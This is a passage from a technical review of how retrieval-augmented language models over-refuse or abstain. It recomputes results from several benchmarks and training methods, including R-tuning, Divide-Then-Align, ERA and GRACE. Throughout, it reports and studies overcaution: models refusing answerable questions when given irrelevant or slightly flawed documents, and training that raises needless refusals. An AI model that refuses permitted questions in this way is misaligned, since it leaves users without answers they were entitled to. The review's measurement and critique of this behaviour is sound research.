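Zhou and colleagues first asked the model each question many times without any documents, and sorted the questions by how reliably it got them right. The model should answer the questions it "highly" or "maybe" knows, and refuse those it knows weakly or not at all. They then asked the questions again with ten documents in the prompt. In one version none of the documents contained the answer, and in another one did. Zhou and colleagues call the documents without the answer irrelevant, but they used a search program to pick documents that resembled the question,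 so most were probably more like the Gurnah report than the tennis report.

### What ten irrelevant documents did

The main results are for Qwen2.5 7B, a 2024 model, on short factual questions. Without any documents, it refused none of the questions it should have answered. With ten irrelevant documents in its context, it refused 35.5% of those questions. When one of the ten documents contained the answer, it again refused none.

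The closed-book rate of zero is less impressive than it looks, because the model hardly ever refused to answer. The published rates fit a set of 300 questions, 152 of which the model should have answered. By those counts, the closed-book model refused only 8 questions and gave 172 wrong answers.

When given irrelevant documents, the model refused 109 of the 300 questions. It refused the questions it should have answered almost as often (54 of 152, or 35.5%) as the others (55 of 148, or 37.2%), which is about what random refusals would produce.

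Besides causing over-refusal, irrelevant documents raised the share of "should answer" questions that the model answered wrongly from 21.7% closed-book to 50.0%. A bit more than half of the lost correct answers became refusals, and the rest became errors. Fixing the over-refusal alone would have left the model with far more errors than it made closed-book.

### Confidence and calibration

A system could avoid some of these mistakes if the model's confidence showed which answers to trust. One way to measure confidence is to sample $m$ answers to the same question (16 in this study) and count the number $n$ that match the most common one. The model's confidence in that answer is $n/m$.

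If the model writes "Annie Ernaux" ten times, "Haruki Murakami" four times and "Abdulrazak Gurnah" twice, its confidence in Ernaux is 10/16, or 0.625. A model is well calibrated if answers with that confidence are right about 62.5% of the time. Zhou and colleagues scored calibration with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower scores are better.

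| | Closed-book | Ten irrelevant documents | One supportive, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| English questions, Llama | 0.127 | 0.192 | 0.026 |
| Chinese questions, Qwen | 0.250 | 0.261 | 0.078 |

A supportive document clearly helped. The harm from irrelevant documents is less certain, because the Chinese score barely changed, and irrelevant documents improved the Llama model's score when it output its confidence in words. The scores also exclude refusals, so each column covers a somewhat different set of answers.

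### Two ways to teach refusal

Zhou and colleagues then trained Qwen to refuse, using two methods. One was R-tuning, an existing method that finds training questions the model gets wrong and fine-tunes the model to answer them with "I don't know". The training prompts contain no documents.

In-context fine-tuning puts documents into the training prompts. The researchers tried several versions:

- With irrelevant documents only, the target is the correct answer if the model knows it and "I don't know" otherwise.
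- With supportive documents only, the target is always the correct answer.
- With both kinds in the same prompt, the target is again always the correct answer.

The table gives correct answers, wrong answers and refusals, worked out from the published rates for 300 questions:

| | Closed-book | Ten irrelevant documents | One supportive, nine irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 120 / 172 / 8 | 32 / 159 / 109 | 259 / 41 / 0 |
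| R-tuning | 96 / 147 / 57 | 25 / 60 / 215 | 238 / 41 / 21 |
| Irrelevant documents | 121 / 148 / 31 | 100 / 73 / 127 | 193 / 38 / 69 |
| Supportive documents | 133 / 167 / 0 | 120 / 180 / 0 | 248 / 52 / 0 |
| Both kinds | 132 / 168 / 0 | 129 / 171 / 0 | 246 / 54 / 0 |

With ten irrelevant documents, R-tuning raised over-refusal from 35.5% to 67.8%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that it taught the model to refuse more, but not to resist noise. That is plausible, because R-tuning doesn't train the model on answerable questions paired with irrelevant documents.

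In-context fine-tuning with irrelevant documents does include such cases, and it reduced over-refusal to 27.0%. Correct answers rose from 32 to 100, and the share of refusals on questions the model should have refused rose from about 50% to 68%. The two versions trained with supportive documents had no over-refusal because they never refused. They still correctly answered most of the questions the model knew the answers to, which suggests that training with documents of any kind made the model more robust to bad ones.

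### Why a better refusal score wasn't enough

R-tuning raised refusal F1, the usual refusal measure, from 0.341 to 0.579 with irrelevant documents. Refusal F1 combines the share of refusals that were right with the share of needed refusals that the model made. Nearly all of the gain came from refusing about twice as often. The share of refusals that were right rose only from 50.5% to 52.1%, and refusing at random would give 49%.

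Calibration got worse at the same time. The overall Brier score with irrelevant documents rose from 0.325 to 0.408. The best score, 0.189, belonged to the model trained with both kinds of document, which never refused and was wrong 57% of the time. This is possible because the two measures concern different things. A refusal score depends on one decision per question, while the Brier score depends on whether the samples disagree more when the answer is wrong. A model can answer everything and still give useful signs of doubt. (If that model had reported 43% confidence in every answer, it would have scored 0.245, so its confidence did carry some information.)

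The training also made the model worse at using good documents. With one supportive document in the prompt, the untrained model answered 259 questions correctly, while the version trained on irrelevant documents answered 193 correctly and refused 69. When the model couldn't answer a training question on its own, the documents didn't supply the answer either, and the target was "I don't know". The model evidently continued to refuse such questions even when a document did supply the answer.

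The refusal scores understate this loss. Zhou and colleagues kept the closed-book labels when they added a supportive document, so 43 of those 69 refusals count as proper even though the answer was in the prompt. They warn against reading much into the refusal scores in this setting. If the model should answer every question whose documents contain the answer, its over-refusal rate was 23% (69 of 300), up from zero before training.

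Whether this training is worthwhile depends on how often retrieval fails. With a wrong-answer penalty of λ = 1, the model trained on irrelevant documents scores 154 points more than the untrained model when all the documents are irrelevant, and 63 points fewer when one is supportive. It therefore scores higher overall if retrieval finds nothing useful for more than about 29% of questions. With λ = 0, the gain is 68 points and the loss is 66, so retrieval would have to fail for about half of the questions before training improved the overall score.

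### Comparing uncertainty with and without documents

A simple way to refuse is to set a limit on uncertainty and refuse whenever the model exceeds it. With irrelevant documents this makes over-refusal worse, because the documents make the model uncertain about things it knows. Zhou and colleagues' alternative also uses the uncertainty of the closed-book answer:

$$\Delta U=U_{\text{with documents}}-U_{\text{closed-book}}$$

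The rule has two stages. The first applies one threshold to the closed-book uncertainty, to detect whether the model already knows the answer, and another to $\Delta U$, to judge what the documents changed. The second applies the ordinary refusal limit, but only to questions the first stage classified as unknown. The researchers chose all the thresholds by trying many combinations on a separate set of questions.

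Suppose uncertainty is 1 minus the agreement among 16 samples, and the refusal limit is 0.4. These invented cases show how such a rule could work for the Nobel question:

| Documents | Closed-book uncertainty | Uncertainty with documents | $\Delta U$ | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis report | 0.06 | 0.50 | +0.44 | Answer from memory |
| Ernaux report | 0.63 | 0.06 | −0.57 | Answer from the document |
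| Tennis report | 0.63 | 0.69 | +0.06 | Refuse |
| Murakami article | 0.63 | 0.06 | −0.57 | Answer from the document, wrongly |

The plain limit would refuse in the first case because it uses only the 0.50. The two-stage rule accounts for the model's low uncertainty before it read about tennis. But it can't distinguish the second case from the fourth, since a false document can remove uncertainty just as well as a true one.

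In the tests all ten documents were irrelevant. "Overall accuracy" here is the share of questions on which the model either answered correctly or properly refused:

| | Plain limit: over-refusal / overall accuracy | Two-stage rule: over-refusal / overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 77.0% / 43.7% | 28.2% / 52.3% |
| Trained on irrelevant documents | 46.2% / 67.3% | 17.6% / 72.9% |
| Trained on supportive documents | 24.3% / 68.3% | 10.6% / 69.7% |

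The rule cut over-refusal by more than half in every row without lowering overall accuracy. It also reduced wrong answers to questions the model should have answered, for example from 9.8% to 5.9% in the second row. The result for the untrained model is hard to interpret. Its F1 for answers rose only from 0.167 to 0.240, but it should have risen much further if over-refusals and wrong answers both fell as much as reported.

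Because no document in this test contained an answer, the results mostly show the value of checking the closed-book answer first, and provide little evidence on whether $\Delta U$ can identify a helpful document. The rule also takes a lot of computation if it uses 16 samples each time, since every question then requires 32 generated answers.

### When the prompt forbids answers from memory

Sometimes the model refuses because its instructions leave it no other choice. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on questions about well-known people and places, such as which team Colin Kaepernick played for. The prompt told the model to answer "based ONLY on the provided context" and to say "Not enough information" if the context fell short. A separate closed-book prompt told it to use its own knowledge. Each condition had 147 runs:

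| | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 83.7% | 0% |
| Three retrieved passages | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| Three true but off-topic passages | 0% | 100% |

The model abstained in every run with off-topic passages, even though it could answer most of the questions from memory. This pattern is very strong, but the 147 runs cover only 37 distinct questions, so a few exceptions in a larger set wouldn't be surprising.

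Ordinary retrieval also made the model less accurate than no retrieval. The model answered eight questions correctly closed-book but not with retrieved passages, and the retriever had missed the answer to all eight. For the Kaepernick question, it named the San Francisco 49ers closed-book but replied "Not enough information" with passages. If a model perfectly follows a prompt to refuse when the passages lack the answer, the share of all questions it over-refuses is roughly the retriever's miss rate times the model's closed-book accuracy on the missed questions. With a miss rate of 15% and an accuracy of 84%, the model over-refuses about 13% of questions.

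Fasolino concludes that the model followed the instruction absolutely, and this seems right. Under strict grounding, which some researchers defend, all 147 abstentions are correct. They are over-refusals only if the operator would have accepted an answer from memory. In that case the prompt is at fault, and changing it would make more sense than retraining the model.

Other tests of the same models also suggest that instructions matter a great deal. In Magic Mushroom, where the prompt told models to decline if they lacked information, Llama 3.1 8B rarely abstained even when every document was noise. That noise included false documents, so the prompt isn't the only difference between the tests. Pure noise raised Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate from 2.7% to 36.3% in the study by Zhou and colleagues but lowered it in Magic Mushroom, where the closed-book prompt also gave it the option to decline.

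Obedience can't fully explain Qwen's results, though. If Qwen had been following a rule to use only the documents, it should have refused all 300 questions when no document contained the answer. If it had also been drawing on its memory, it should have got about 120 right, as it did closed-book. It did neither, and the 159 wrong answers it gave are a defect under either policy.

Fasolino's closed-book condition changed the instruction and removed the passages at the same time, so it doesn't separate the two effects. A cleaner experiment would keep the off-topic passages and change only the instruction about using the context. DeclineCraft comes closer by comparing a strict prompt with one that let the model answer from memory, and changing the prompt removed most of the refusals of answerable questions.

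### Abstaining is not the same as noticing a falsehood

In Fasolino's main experiment, a program altered the retrieved passages by replacing names, changing numbers or inserting "not". For example, it turned "the Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" into a sentence about Madrid. Among questions the model had answered correctly from the original passages, the share it no longer answered correctly was 0.4% when the program found nothing to edit, 35.7% with one altered passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

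Some of these failures were refusals. The overall abstention rate was 34.8% with one altered passage and 62.9% with three. This increase doesn't necessarily mean the model detected the tampering, because 57.6% of the answers that repeated a planted name or number also declined to commit, for example by quoting the false value and then saying the context was insufficient. The model also abstained every time it got harmless off-topic passages. An operator who sees abstentions rise therefore can't tell whether someone has altered the documents or the retriever has started returning irrelevant passages.

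### Documents with small flaws

A cautious model may also refuse because of a flaw that doesn't affect the answer. Muhamed and colleagues' benchmark tests for this. They took 100 Natural Questions items that all their leading models had answered correctly and introduced flaws at three levels of severity. A model should refuse at the medium and high levels but still answer at the low level, where the uncertainty is slight and a competent model should resolve it. In an invented example of a low-level flaw, a passage gives the date of the Nobel announcement as "early October" in one sentence and "6 October" in another, when the question only asks who won.

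The models came out in 2024 and 2025. On the version with one passage per question, their error rates were:

| | False refusals (answerable items) | Missed refusals (unanswerable items) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.8% | 4.3% |
| Claude models | 32–42% | about 11% |
| o4-mini | 17.8% | 21.5% |

Models that refused fewer answerable questions tended to miss more necessary refusals, with a correlation of −0.78 between the two error rates.

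The 62.8% figure comes from answerable items that all contain deliberate defects, not from ordinary documents. The same models had answered the undamaged questions correctly. The prompt also encourages caution by forbidding outside knowledge, describing six kinds of flaw with an example of each, and giving the model a code for refusing on each ground. A model given this list may look harder for flaws than it would in normal use. Some of the refusals may also be reasonable, since an expert who checked 180 items rejected about 7% of them as badly made.

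GPT-4o's caution could still be worthwhile if wrong answers do enough harm. Compared with o4-mini, it answered 45 fewer of every 100 answerable items and gave about 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 unanswerable ones. If answerable and unanswerable items are equally common, and nearly all answers to answerable items are correct (the paper reports few wrong ones), GPT-4o scores higher only when λ, the penalty for a wrong answer relative to the credit for a correct one, is above about 2.6.

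With ten passages per question, some models differed more in how often they refused. Amazon's Nova Premier failed to refuse 53.7% of the questions it should have refused. GPT-4o remained cautious and attempted only 49 of the answerable questions, compared with 357 for Nova Premier.

Model size didn't have a consistent effect. Llama 3.1 70B was about three times as good as the 8B version at refusing for the right reason, but slightly worse at answering. Refusal accuracy in the Qwen1.5 family stayed below 17% at every size from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

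### Answers that take some work to find

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) measures over-refusal with documents that fully support the answer. Its 54 answerable questions concern invented companies, products and people, so the model can't answer from memory. The questions are available in Japanese and English, and many require the model to combine documents, calculate something or read a table. For example, the model has to work out that a company ranked third in 2024 from a document that lists it as second in 2025, up one place from the year before.

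The 15 models are mostly from 2025. The second column below is the share of answerable questions on which a model abstained, averaged over the two languages, and the third is its accuracy on 60 questions that called for abstention:

| | Over-refusal | Correct abstention: Japanese / English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.9% | 95.0% / 96.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.3% | 60.0% / 83.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.7% | 76.7% / 91.7% |
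| GPT-4.1 | 8.3% | 85.0% / 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 6.5% | 90.0% / 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 80.0% / 88.3% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.8% | 78.3% / 86.7% |

Claude Sonnet 4 abstained correctly most often, but it also refused the most questions it could have answered. GPT-5 came within a few points of Claude's correct abstentions with a quarter of the over-refusals, and Llama 3.1 8B did badly on both measures. So the trade-off between failing to abstain and over-refusing isn't fixed, and a more capable model can reduce both errors.

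The test is small. Claude's average comes from 8 refusals out of 54 in Japanese and 20 out of 54 in English, although the questions are meant to be the same in both languages. GPT-4.1 mini's 2.8% is three refusals in total.

Nor are all of these refusals clearly mistakes. Itai and colleagues count any abstention on an answerable question as unnecessary, even if the model would have answered wrongly. Llama 3.1 8B averaged only 25.5% on the answerable categories in Japanese, so many of its abstentions probably replaced wrong answers. Similarly, when large tables were split into pieces and shuffled, nearly all the models failed to extract the right data, and they often abstained. These questions may have been too hard for the models even though the evidence was in the prompt. Keeping the tables whole is probably the better remedy here.

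Smaller models can also fail to answer correctly even when given a single passage that contains the answer. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified 2,588 such failures by four models. Refusals made up 20% of the failures for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, 7% for the 3-billion-parameter one and 24% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The rate doesn't consistently rise or fall with size, and the paper suggests that the variation comes from differences in how the developers trained the models to follow instructions. In most of the other failures, the models produced text with no meaningful connection to the passage.

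### Do some model families refuse more?

Itai and colleagues describe Claude as the most prone to over-refusal and cite an earlier study that found the same, though that study looked at safety-related refusals. In retrieval, which models over-refuse most depends on the benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4 refused about three times as many answerable questions as GPT-4.1 in LIT-RAGBench, but the Claude models refused far fewer than GPT-4o in the benchmark by Muhamed and colleagues. In the latter, GPT-4o was the most cautious model and o4-mini, also from OpenAI, was the least.

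Llama 3.1 8B is just as inconsistent. It was second-worst for over-refusal in LIT-RAGBench, abstained every time in Fasolino's off-topic condition, and almost never abstained in Magic Mushroom. A model's company or family is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave with a particular prompt and set of documents.

### Search agents and the newest models

When models can run their own searches, answering questions they should refuse may be the bigger problem. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) tested agents on multi-step questions that have no valid answer because of a flaw in one of the steps. Searching turned correct refusals into failures more often than it turned failures into correct refusals. Documents can contradict a false premise, but agents have no comparable signal to stop when the answer is unknown. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that live web search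 gave the best accuracy on answerable questions but lower accuracy at abstaining, perhaps because models treat unanswerable questions as ones that need more searching.

Most of the over-refusal results above concern models from 2025 or earlier. For the models of late 2026, the closest evidence comes from a test of factual knowledge that the firm Artificial Analysis introduced in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) and revised in October 2026. It is not a retrieval test. It measures what models know from training, and its "hallucination rate" is the share of failures in which the model gave a wrong answer when it could have declined:

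$$\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly correct}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The rate varies widely among current models. The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists it as 4% for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. The accuracy and net score on the same page imply a rate of more than 50% for Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort.

A high rate doesn't necessarily mean many errors, because it covers only the questions that a model fails to answer correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. Since the net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the model answers about 12% of all the questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't answer correctly. GPT-6.2 Astra comes second in accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the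 #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), but accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model guesses instead of abstaining.

A low rate doesn't show good judgement either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate, 8%, but it could reach that rate by declining most questions. The test doesn't measure how many of the declined questions a model could have answered. Measuring this would require asking those questions again without allowing the model to decline, then repeating the whole test with retrieved documents.

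## Choosing when to answer: thresholds and training

A model that abstains less usually makes more mistakes, so an operator has to decide how many lost answers one avoided error is worth. The wrong-answer penalty λ expresses that decision as a number. It also gives a rule for whether to answer each question, but applying the rule requires an estimate of how likely the answer is to be correct.

### The break-even probability

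When a correct answer scores 1 point and a wrong one loses λ points, an answer with probability $p$ of being correct has an expected score of $p-\lambda(1-p)$. Answering beats abstaining, which scores 0, when $p>\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. This threshold is 1/2 for λ = 1 and 9/10 for λ = 9. Suppose a model is 70% likely to be right that Annie Ernaux won the prize. Its expected score for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 with λ = 1 and 0.7 − 2.7 = −2 with λ = 9, so it should abstain when λ = 9.

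The same thing happens over a whole set of questions. Take 100 invented questions, of which the model has a 95% chance of answering 40 correctly, a 70% chance for another 30, and a 30% chance for the last 30:

| Questions answered | Expected correct / wrong | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 68 / 32 | 36 | −220 |
| The 70 likeliest to be right | 59 / 11 | 48 | −40 |
| The 40 likeliest to be right | 38 / 2 | 36 | 20 |

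The threshold applies to each answer individually, not to average accuracy. With λ = 9, suppose the system answers the 40 easiest questions and ten of the middle group. It gets 45 of 50 right, so its selective accuracy is 90%, but its score is 45 − 9 × 5 = 0. Answering only the 40 easiest would have scored 20. A system that meets an operator's target of "90% accuracy on answered questions" can therefore give many answers that lower its score.

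### Why documents disturb the estimate

A running system has no access to $p$ and has to rely on some measure of confidence. If a model reports 95% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time, the error does no harm at λ = 1, because both numbers are above the 50% threshold. At λ = 9 the threshold is 90%, so the model answers when it should abstain and loses an expected 2 points per answer. When penalties are high, confidence therefore has to be accurate near the top of the scale, where models are often overconfident.

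Retrieved text can change a model's confidence and its chance of being right by different amounts. The tennis report may make a model doubt an answer it knows, and the Murakami article may make it sure of a wrong one. Joren and colleagues found that three models from 2024 abstained less often once they had documents:

| | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
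| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this is the intended effect of retrieval, since the documents supplied answers that the models lacked. But the models also gave many wrong answers when the context was insufficient, and Joren and colleagues suspect that having any context makes a model more confident.

A threshold chosen without documents is therefore unlikely to suit a system that uses them. An operator can instead collect labelled examples with documents in the prompt and measure how often the model's answers are right at each level of confidence. As with conformal filtering, this works only while new questions resemble the labelled ones.

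### Combining confidence with a sufficiency label

The same confidence may also mean different things in different contexts. A model that is 80% sure might usually be right when the documents settle the question and often wrong when they don't. Joren and colleagues built a method called selective generation on this idea:

1. The model answers from the retrieved text and rates its own answer. For Gemini and GPT, the prompt asks for the two most likely answers with their probabilities, and the system keeps the likelier one. For the open model Gemma, the system samples 20 answers and asks the model five times whether the answer is correct.
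2. FLAMe, a language model with 24 billion parameters, labels the context as sufficient or insufficient. It reads 1,600 tokens at a time, and the context counts as sufficient if any one piece does.
3. A logistic regression, fitted to examples with known outcomes, combines the two signals to predict whether the answer is wrong.
4. The system abstains if the resulting score falls short of a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers coverage and should raise selective accuracy.

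If $c$ is the self-rated confidence and $s$ is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, the estimated chance that the answer is correct has the form

$$\hat p=\sigma(w_0+w_1c+w_2s)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the fitting determines the weights. With invented weights of −2, 3 and 1.5, an answer with confidence 0.6 gets $\hat p=0.79$ if the context is sufficient and 0.45 if it isn't. With λ = 1, the system would answer in the first case and abstain in the second. An answer with confidence 0.9 and insufficient context gets 0.67, so strong parametric knowledge can still make up for poor documents. With λ = 9, the system would abstain in all three cases.

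Joren and colleagues compared this with a threshold on confidence alone. On HotpotQA, adding the label raised selective accuracy by over 10% for Gemma 2 27B at its most accurate settings, and by over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro near 70% coverage. If the Gemini gain means 5 percentage points, the system gives 3.5 more correct answers and 3.5 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. This raises the score by 7 points at λ = 1 and by 35 at λ = 9.

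For Gemma on Musique, the regression gave the sufficiency label a weight of zero, so the two methods were identical. Gemma answered only 18.4% of these questions correctly overall, and Joren and colleagues think its self-rated confidence already predicted most of the errors. The sufficiency label can't improve those predictions much if the model usually fails even with sufficient context.

The method has two more weaknesses. FLAMe reads the context in pieces, so it may mislabel a multi-hop question if the two necessary facts fall into different pieces. The Murakami article is sufficient context by definition, so the label would raise the score of a wrong answer. But selective generation leaves the model's answers unchanged, works with models whose weights are secret, and lets an operator change the threshold at any time.

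### Preference pairs for each combination

Training can change the answers themselves, but the model may simply learn to refuse more, as it did in R-tuning with irrelevant documents. Joren and colleagues also tried fine-tuning models with "I don't know" for some of the target answers. The trained models often gave more correct answers, but they still answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

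Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Divide-Then-Align*, started with models that others had trained to answer despite noise. One of them, Ret-Robust, came from Yoran and colleagues' work. These models coped fairly well with bad passages but almost never abstained. To correct this, Sun and colleagues sorted questions by whether the model knew the answer and whether the documents contained it, and wrote pairs of preferred and rejected responses for each combination:

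| | Preferred | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows, documents contain the answer | Correct answer | "I don't know" |
| Model knows, documents are noise | Correct answer | "I don't know"; the model's wrong answer with the documents |
| Model does not know, documents contain the answer | Correct answer | "I don't know"; the model's wrong answers with and without the documents |
| Model does not know, documents are noise | "I don't know" | The model's wrong answers with and without the documents; the correct answer |

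The training objective has three parts. The main one is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response $y_c$ more probable relative to the rejected one $y_r$:

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\tau\,[\log p(y_c)-\log p(y_r)]\big)$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how strongly the difference affects the loss. The loss is 0.69 when the two responses are equally probable and shrinks as the preferred one becomes more probable relative to the other. Because the loss depends only on the difference, training can reduce it by making the rejected response less probable without making the preferred one more probable. Sun and colleagues therefore added ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred response. The third part trains the model to predict which of the four combinations a question belongs to.

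The tests used 3,000 questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions, with three retrieved passages each. In this table, overall accuracy counts both correct answers and proper abstentions:

| | Overall accuracy | Correct, answerable questions | Correct, model knows but documents are noise | Abstained, unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (RAAT) | 46.2% | 70.2% | 76.3% | 0% |
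| with Divide-Then-Align | 64.1% | 63.7% | 68.9% | 65.0% |
| Llama 2 13B (Ret-Robust) | 51.6% | 71.0% | 90.0% | 0% |
| with Divide-Then-Align | 64.8% | 67.9% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 8B (ChatQA) | 46.1% | 60.9% | 54.5% | 10.2% |
| with Divide-Then-Align | 65.5% | 64.5% | 62.8% | 67.9% |

The models learned to abstain on most unanswerable questions, but they also began to refuse questions they should have answered. Calculated from the published rates, over-refusal was about 21%, 12% and 17% for the three trained models. The two Llama 2 models refused some questions whose answers they knew, even though the training pairs marked "I don't know" as the rejected response for such questions.

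For most penalties the exchange was still a good one. The 7B model lost about 130 correct answers and avoided about 950 wrong ones, so training improved its score whenever λ was above roughly 0.14. (These counts treat lucky correct answers as wrong, which flatters the trained model a little.)

Removing parts of the method shows which ones prevent over-refusal. Without DPO, the 7B model abstained on 78.6% of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 38.8% of the answerable ones. Without the ordinary fine-tuning, it abstained on just 3.5% of the unanswerable questions. When Sun and colleagues left out the examples in which the model knows the answer and the documents are noise, its accuracy on such questions fell from 68.9% to 47.9%. Such examples evidently teach a model to trust its memory, though imperfectly.

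The method's performance on new kinds of data is less certain. Sun and colleagues found that it still improved overall accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions, though the change of subject affected its performance. A later comparison on questions about news events was much less favourable to it.

### Separate evidence for memory and documents

That comparison comes from Shin and colleagues. Their method, ERA, uses the same preferred and rejected responses but changes how much each training example counts.

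ERA adds two small components, called heads, to the language model. The document head works from the model's internal state after it has read the question and the documents, and the memory head from its state after the question alone. Each head outputs an amount of evidence $e_k\ge0$ for each of the four combinations, which ERA converts into beliefs $b_k$ and a leftover uncertainty $u$:

$$b_k=\frac{e_k}{S},\qquad u=\frac{4}{S},\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{4}(e_k+1)$$

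The beliefs and the uncertainty add up to 1, so a head with little evidence for any option has high uncertainty. An ordinary classifier would instead have to spread all its probability over the four options.

ERA then adds up each head's belief that the documents contain the answer ("yes") and its belief that they don't ("no"). The conflict between the heads is

$$\kappa=m_{\text{mem}}(\text{yes})\,m_{\text{doc}}(\text{no})+m_{\text{mem}}(\text{no})\,m_{\text{doc}}(\text{yes})$$

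and the DPO loss for the example gets the weight $1+\gamma\kappa(1-u_{\text{doc}})$, with $\gamma=1$ in the experiments. Suppose the document head has beliefs of 0.7 for yes and 0.1 for no, with 0.2 uncertainty, and the memory head has 0.1 and 0.5, with 0.4 uncertainty. The conflict is 0.01 + 0.35 = 0.36, and the weight is 1 + 0.36 × 0.8 ≈ 1.29. The model would learn somewhat more from this example than from one without conflict.

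Both heads learn to predict whether the documents contain the answer, and the memory head in effect does so from the question alone. So $\kappa$ doesn't compare two answers, although Shin and colleagues describe it as the conflict between parametric knowledge and retrieved evidence. If a model would answer "Ernaux" from memory but the documents are about Murakami, $\kappa$ wouldn't necessarily be high.

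In the tests, Shin and colleagues applied both methods to two models from 2024 and 2025. The rates below come from the paper, except for over-refusal, which follows from them:

| | Correct, answerable questions | Correct, model knows but documents are noise | Abstained, unanswerable questions | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, Divide-Then-Align | 43.6% | 38.0% | 47.6% | about 15% |
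| Qwen3 8B, ERA | 62.2% | 60.6% | 40.8% | about 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Divide-Then-Align | 49.0% | 51.0% | 59.6% | about 27% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ERA | 53.7% | 50.4% | 75.9% | about 31% |

ERA gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones with both models, so it scores higher whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. It abstained less with Qwen and more with Llama. Neither method solved the problem of noise. When the documents were noise, the trained models correctly answered at most 61% of the known questions, even though Shin and colleagues counted a question as known only if all ten closed-book answers were correct.

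It is harder to say whether ERA beats a simple confidence threshold. The paper reports better combined scores for ERA, but its precision and recall figures for the thresholds don't account for every question in the test set. For one threshold with Llama, they leave about 40% of questions neither answered nor declined.

To test the methods on new data, Shin and colleagues made questions from Wikipedia's lists of events from 2010 to 2025. Each question came with one document containing the answer, four on the same topic without it, and five unrelated ones. With Qwen3 8B, Divide-Then-Align abstained on most of the unanswerable questions but also refused many answerable ones. ERA's F1 score for answering was about twice as high, and it still abstained well. Shin and colleagues conclude that Divide-Then-Align had memorised patterns of refusal from its training data. The test shows that ERA transfers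 better to a new source of questions, but many of the events are old enough for the models to have learned about them, so it isn't purely a test of unseen facts.

### Rewards in stages

In GRACE, the method from Zhao and colleagues, the model learns by trial and error instead of from fixed pairs of responses. It either quotes supporting sentences from the documents or warns that they are insufficient, before giving its final response. The reward depends on how far a response gets:

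| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong judgement of sufficiency | 0.5 |
| Correctly says that the documents are insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly says that they are sufficient | 1.5, plus points for matching the reference evidence and answer |

For each prompt, the model writes eight responses, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose the documents are insufficient, and six responses say so while two don't. The average reward is 1.25. Subtracting this average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the six responses a weight of +0.58 each and the other two −1.73 each. Training therefore discourages each of the rare mistakes about three times as strongly as it encourages each correct response.

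When the model knows the answer and the documents are noise, GRACE rewards it only for giving the warning, while Divide-Then-Align and ERA train it to answer from memory without a warning.

Zhao and colleagues built the training data with five kinds of retrieval, including random passages. They included the gold passages in half of the contexts and removed them from the other half. This keeps the model from succeeding with a shortcut such as treating all unrelated text as insufficient. But this method also assumes that a context without the gold passages is insufficient, and Kochergin and Konovalov showed how often that is false when the retriever is good.

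The results cover QASPER, which has questions about scientific papers, and HotpotQA. A response to insufficient documents counts as right if it flags the gap, even if the answer after it is wrong:

| | QASPER: answered correctly / flagged insufficient documents | HotpotQA: answered correctly / flagged insufficient documents |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompt with three examples | 78.8% / 42.2% | 89.5% / 60.8% |
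| Qwen3 4B, GRACE | 74.3% / 74.9% | 91.6% / 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt with three examples | 70.6% / 30.7% | 27.4% / 89.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GRACE | 70.1% / 74.5% | 88.9% / 44.6% |

GRACE improved the balance between answering and abstaining in all four cases, but not always by making the model abstain more. On HotpotQA, the untrained Llama model flagged almost every context as insufficient, and training made it flag too few. Other reward schemes did worse. TrustAlign, applied to the same Qwen model, flagged 97% of the insufficient HotpotQA contexts but answered only 11% of the answerable questions correctly. ARENA, whose reward doesn't account for missing evidence, answered 91% of the answerable questions correctly but flagged only 39% of the insufficient contexts.

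Zhao and colleagues report that GRACE lost an average of about 2 points of overall accuracy when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another, and that it still beat the untrained model. The second claim looks doubtful. The published figures appear to be for Qwen3 4B on HotpotQA, with four retrieval set-ups. The transferred model scored 90.0%, 78.0%, 73.2% and 83.6%, and the untrained one scored 91.6%, 77.8%, 72.4% and 85.0%. On this evidence, training on one dataset did not improve overall accuracy on the other.

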